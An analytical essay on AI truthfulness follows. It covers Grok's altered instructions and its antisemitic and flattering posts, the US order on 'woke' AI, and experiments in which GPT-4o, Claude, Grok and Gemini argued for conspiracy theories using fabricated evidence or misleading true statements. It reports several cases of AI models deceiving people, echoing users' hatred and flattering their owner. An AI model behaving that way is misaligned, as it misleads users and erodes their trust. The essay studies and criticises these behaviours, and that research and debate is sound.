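Grok is the closest thing to a public test of Musk's approach, because its owner promised a chatbot without the moralising of other companies' chatbots. In February 2025, Grok 3 had instructions to avoid sources critical of Musk and Trump, according to United Nations University. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on other subjects. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that somebody had changed Grok's instructions on 14 May to make it give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

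Grok also questioned the accepted number of Holocaust deaths that month. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI hadn't made clear whether the same change was responsible. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, review employees' edits more strictly and have staff watch for incidents around the clock.

The July episode comes closer to a test of removing tact. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By Tuesday, Grok was attacking Jews and had repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler", according to Fortune (2025).

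xAI then experimented with Grok's instructions to find out which lines had caused the posts. Willison (2025) quotes the three it blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Musk's own explanation, quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

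These explanations are compatible. Permission to offend people doesn't make a model more accurate, and an instruction to match the user's tone leads it to answer hateful posts with hateful replies. In this respect the July Grok was sycophantic, because it agreed with antisemitic users. None of the three lines required accuracy. They may not be the full explanation, though. They don't include the line Czopek describes, and The Decoder called xAI's account a flimsy excuse, adding that publishing the instructions leaves the training data and methods hidden.

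xAI responded by adding rules. The revised instructions still allowed politically incorrect claims, but only with empirical evidence behind them. They told Grok to search for sources representing all sides, and to assume that opinions it found in the media were biased. The demand for evidence should make answers more accurate. The assumption about the media is a judgement about whom to trust, which Musk has often expressed and which some users wouldn't share.

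In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk again blamed manipulative prompts, but even if he was right, a chatbot meant to seek the truth had made an absurd claim that flattered its owner.

In February and May, someone at xAI gave Grok a political instruction when it was supposed to have none, and in July the company relaxed one restraint while also pushing Grok to please its audience. Grok did not become more accurate by losing a constraint in any of these cases. However, they are poor evidence of how Grok usually behaves, because only its failures made the news. Grok's fact-checks matched professional ones nearly as often as those matched each other. This doesn't measure its political lean, because its errors could all favour the same party, but it does suggest that Grok had plenty of accurate information available throughout. Its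 instructions changed over one holiday weekend, which was too short a time for its knowledge to have changed much.

### A federal definition of truth-seeking

Two weeks after the MechaHitler posts, Trump made truth-seeking a condition of selling language models to the American government. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models." His order allows agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

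The order therefore adds constraints instead of removing them, and parts of it would help. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing the model's instructions. Grok's February instruction to avoid sources critical of Musk and Trump would have been hard to defend under that principle if it was hidden from users.

But the order is also one-sided. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" an ideological dogma and criticizes models that incorporate concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers can measure whether employers treat identical job applications differently according to the applicant's race, but a company that wants federal contracts now has a reason to train its model to avoid the question. The model would still be evasive to avoid giving offence, though to a different group of people.

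*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum issued in December, explains how agencies must apply the order. At a minimum, they must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and has performed, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for tests of bias, such as pairs of political prompts, and for scores on honesty or accuracy. An agency can meet the minimum without itself testing whether the model's outputs are accurate.

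The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, turned the order into contract terms. Its March 2026 draft would have barred AI systems from refusing a task because of the vendor's own policies, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. Removing such refusals would give an agency more answers, but not necessarily truer ones. The final clause takes effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It calls for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that GSA cut the list of principles. The government kept the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content".

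### An AI that argues for conspiracy theories

We can't learn what refusals do from Grok or the order, since a model can refuse requests without having any political slant. The best evidence comes from four experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Costello and two of his co-authors had earlier used GPT-4 Turbo to talk believers out of conspiracy theories. In the new experiments, models argued for conspiracy theories as well as against them.

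The 3,996 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. Each participant then discussed the theory with a model that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed almost all the safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third used the ordinary version, but with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

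| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory: change in belief (points) | Arguing against it: change in belief (points) | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Removing the safeguards made no clear difference to how far the model moved people in either direction, mainly because the safeguards had hardly restrained it. The ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards. One participant gave a 49 per cent rating to the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That rating rose to 99 per cent after the ordinary GPT-4o supplied some fabricated evidence.

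When arguing against conspiracy theories, the model without safeguards made false claims more than twice as often as the ordinary version. If safeguards kept a model from telling the truth, removing them should have made it more accurate, at least when it was arguing for the truth. The result is evidence against Musk's argument, but only modest evidence, because the two experiments recruited people separately and the procedure that removed the safeguards may have had other effects.

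Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success in promoting theories by roughly two thirds but did not detectably reduce its success in refuting them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. To follow the instruction, GPT-4o must already have been fairly good at identifying which of its claims were false. It had the same ability in both experiments, and adding a few sentences to its instructions changed how it used that ability.

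The constraints didn't stop the model from misleading people. When the constrained model argued for the theory, it had 64 per cent of the ordinary version's effect, mostly by using true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. For example, an accurate list of secret government programmes can make an imaginary programme seem likely.

On average the truth had no advantage when the model was free to lie, but in the first experiment 16 per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. People who heard the case for their theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger, felt it gave them more new information, and trusted AI more afterwards than the other group did. A company that had its chatbot mislead people in this way might therefore not lose any customers.

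The fourth experiment gave the same permission to invent evidence to four newer models with their normal safeguards.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Tried to do so | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and people left believing it less. Musk had accused OpenAI, which made GPT-5.2, of training its models to be politically correct. This result doesn't show that tact makes a model honest, because Gemini, which Musk also regarded as having a left-wing bias, made false claims roughly as freely as his own Grok. The results fit a simpler explanation, that a model tells the truth here if its developer has made it unwilling to mislead people, whatever the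 developer's politics. The researchers used Grok 4 without the instructions that xAI gives it on X.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. They wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share them. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok raised that share by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Perhaps people expect to lose face if they post something false, as the minister does when she considers her crime figure. The researchers didn't ask anyone to publish a post, so we don't know how far real posts would follow the same pattern.

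### Rules that require honesty

The instruction to GPT-4o resembles a 2021 proposal by Evans and colleagues that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A minister's chatbot that credits her policy with the whole fall in crime would be negligent if any good model could find the comparison with similar cities. A 2021 model, with no web access, might have been excused. The standard therefore gets stricter as AI gets better.

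"Truthful AI" proposes a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because nobody agrees on what a model believes. The paper also identifies a loophole in an honesty rule. A company could train its model to believe sincerely that the company's products are safe, and the model would then pass every test of honesty while misinforming customers. Under the proposal, one kind of institution would certify systems before release, and another would rule on challenged statements. The paper suggests that society could hold AI to higher standards than people, since it costs less to monitor a machine and we have less reason to protect its right to lie.

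Costello's experiment suggests that such a rule would remove most of the invented evidence but leave the paltering, which misleads people with true statements. Tarsney wants a stricter standard for this reason. People tolerate mild deception from one another, such as an advertisement that mentions a safety award and leaves out a rival's better one, because they expect it and are about as clever as the person deceiving them. With AI, they may not expect it or be as clever as the system. Tarsney trusts his navigation app so much that it could easily send him past particular restaurants without saying anything false.

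He proposes two safeguards. The first is "extreme transparency", which would require anyone publishing AI-generated content to disclose the exact model, the prompt and the full unedited output. The second is a defensive AI system that detects misleading statements and adds context for the reader. He argues that this system needn't have goals of its own, and that it could offer some protection even against a more powerful AI that does have them.

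Costello and colleagues tried a close version of both safeguards together, though for ethical reasons. After a model had promoted a conspiracy theory, they told the participant that the model might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the whole conversation, including the first model's instructions, and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below its starting level. The participant whose belief in chemical spraying had reached 99 finished at 10.

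A defender would have a harder job outside the laboratory. It normally wouldn't see the persuader's instructions unless the law required disclosure, it might arrive days later or never, and no researcher would be there to announce that the first AI had been misleading. Grok's case suggests that disclosure alone has limited effect. xAI had published the line about politically incorrect claims, which helped reporters explain the July posts afterwards but didn't prevent any of them.

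Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes a rule against telling even white lies and against creating false impressions with true statements or selective emphasis. Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It may state an unwelcome fact tactfully, but shouldn't give a false answer for the sake of tact. These norms cover sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay at a user's request doesn't count as lying. OpenAI has similar rules in its Model Spec, a published guide to how its models should behave. They should not mislead users by stating falsehoods or leaving out important facts, or steer users towards an agenda.

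Such documents describe how a company wants its model to behave, and the model may behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6 came out shortly after the constitution and promoted conspiracy theories in 97 per cent of conversations when its instructions told it to. The person reading hadn't asked for this, so it is hard to excuse as persuasive writing on request. OpenAI had published a Model Spec before releasing the version of GPT-4o used in these experiments, and that model complied as readily as Claude. GPT-5.2 mostly didn't comply. Someone choosing a chatbot would learn more from a test like Costello's than from either document.

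Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that distort people's behaviour with subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It applies even if nobody intended to distort behaviour, which brings the law fairly close to Tarsney's approach. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty in harmful ways.

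The conditions exclude a great deal of deception and persuasion. A chatbot that persuades someone that aircraft are spraying chemicals has deceived them, but Article 5 wouldn't apply unless the belief also led to a harmful decision, such as refusing medical treatment. Applying Article 5 to a 5-point push towards a candidate would be even harder, because a lawyer would have to show that the push changed a particular person's or group's vote and that the change did significant harm.

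### Who decides what counts as true

A rule against falsehood requires someone to decide what is false, and that person can abuse the position. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests might capture the institutions they proposed and use them for censorship and propaganda. During the COVID-19 pandemic, social media platforms removed or labelled posts that contradicted health authorities, who were sometimes mistaken. Officially certifying a model could make such errors worse, because people would trust it more than a model they knew to be unreliable.

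The American order has revived this worry. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025) compares the order to China's state-driven approach. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She fears officials could apply the phrase to any views they dislike.

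One answer is to have several evaluators. Suppose there are five, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of falling under some faction's control. The chance that at least one does is about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵), and a developer free to choose its evaluator could use that one to certify a dishonest model. If users see all five verdicts, any evaluator that remains sound can warn them, and the chance that all five are controlled is only about 0.2 per cent (0.3⁵). Real evaluators wouldn't be independent, since the same government or funders might influence several of them, but publishing every verdict would still help.

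The rules also differ in how much power they give officials. A duty to disclose a model's instructions doesn't require anyone to rule on what is true. An evaluator can enforce an honesty rule by questioning the model, without knowing the right answer. Truthfulness rules cover models that sincerely believe falsehoods, which honesty rules miss, but they require someone to know the right answer and so give officials the most control.

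That control matters little for questions about the poverty rate but a great deal for questions about the causes of crime. On disputed questions, an evaluator could penalise only unjustified confidence. It would penalise "the policy cut crime by 20 per cent" but not "the policy probably reduced crime, though estimates differ". The evaluator would still have to decide which questions are disputed, and partisans disagree about that too.

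Without such rules, whoever owns the model would decide. xAI needed no outside approval to change Grok's instructions in July 2025. But GSA had to put its contract clause through two rounds of public comment, and critics got most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles" removed.
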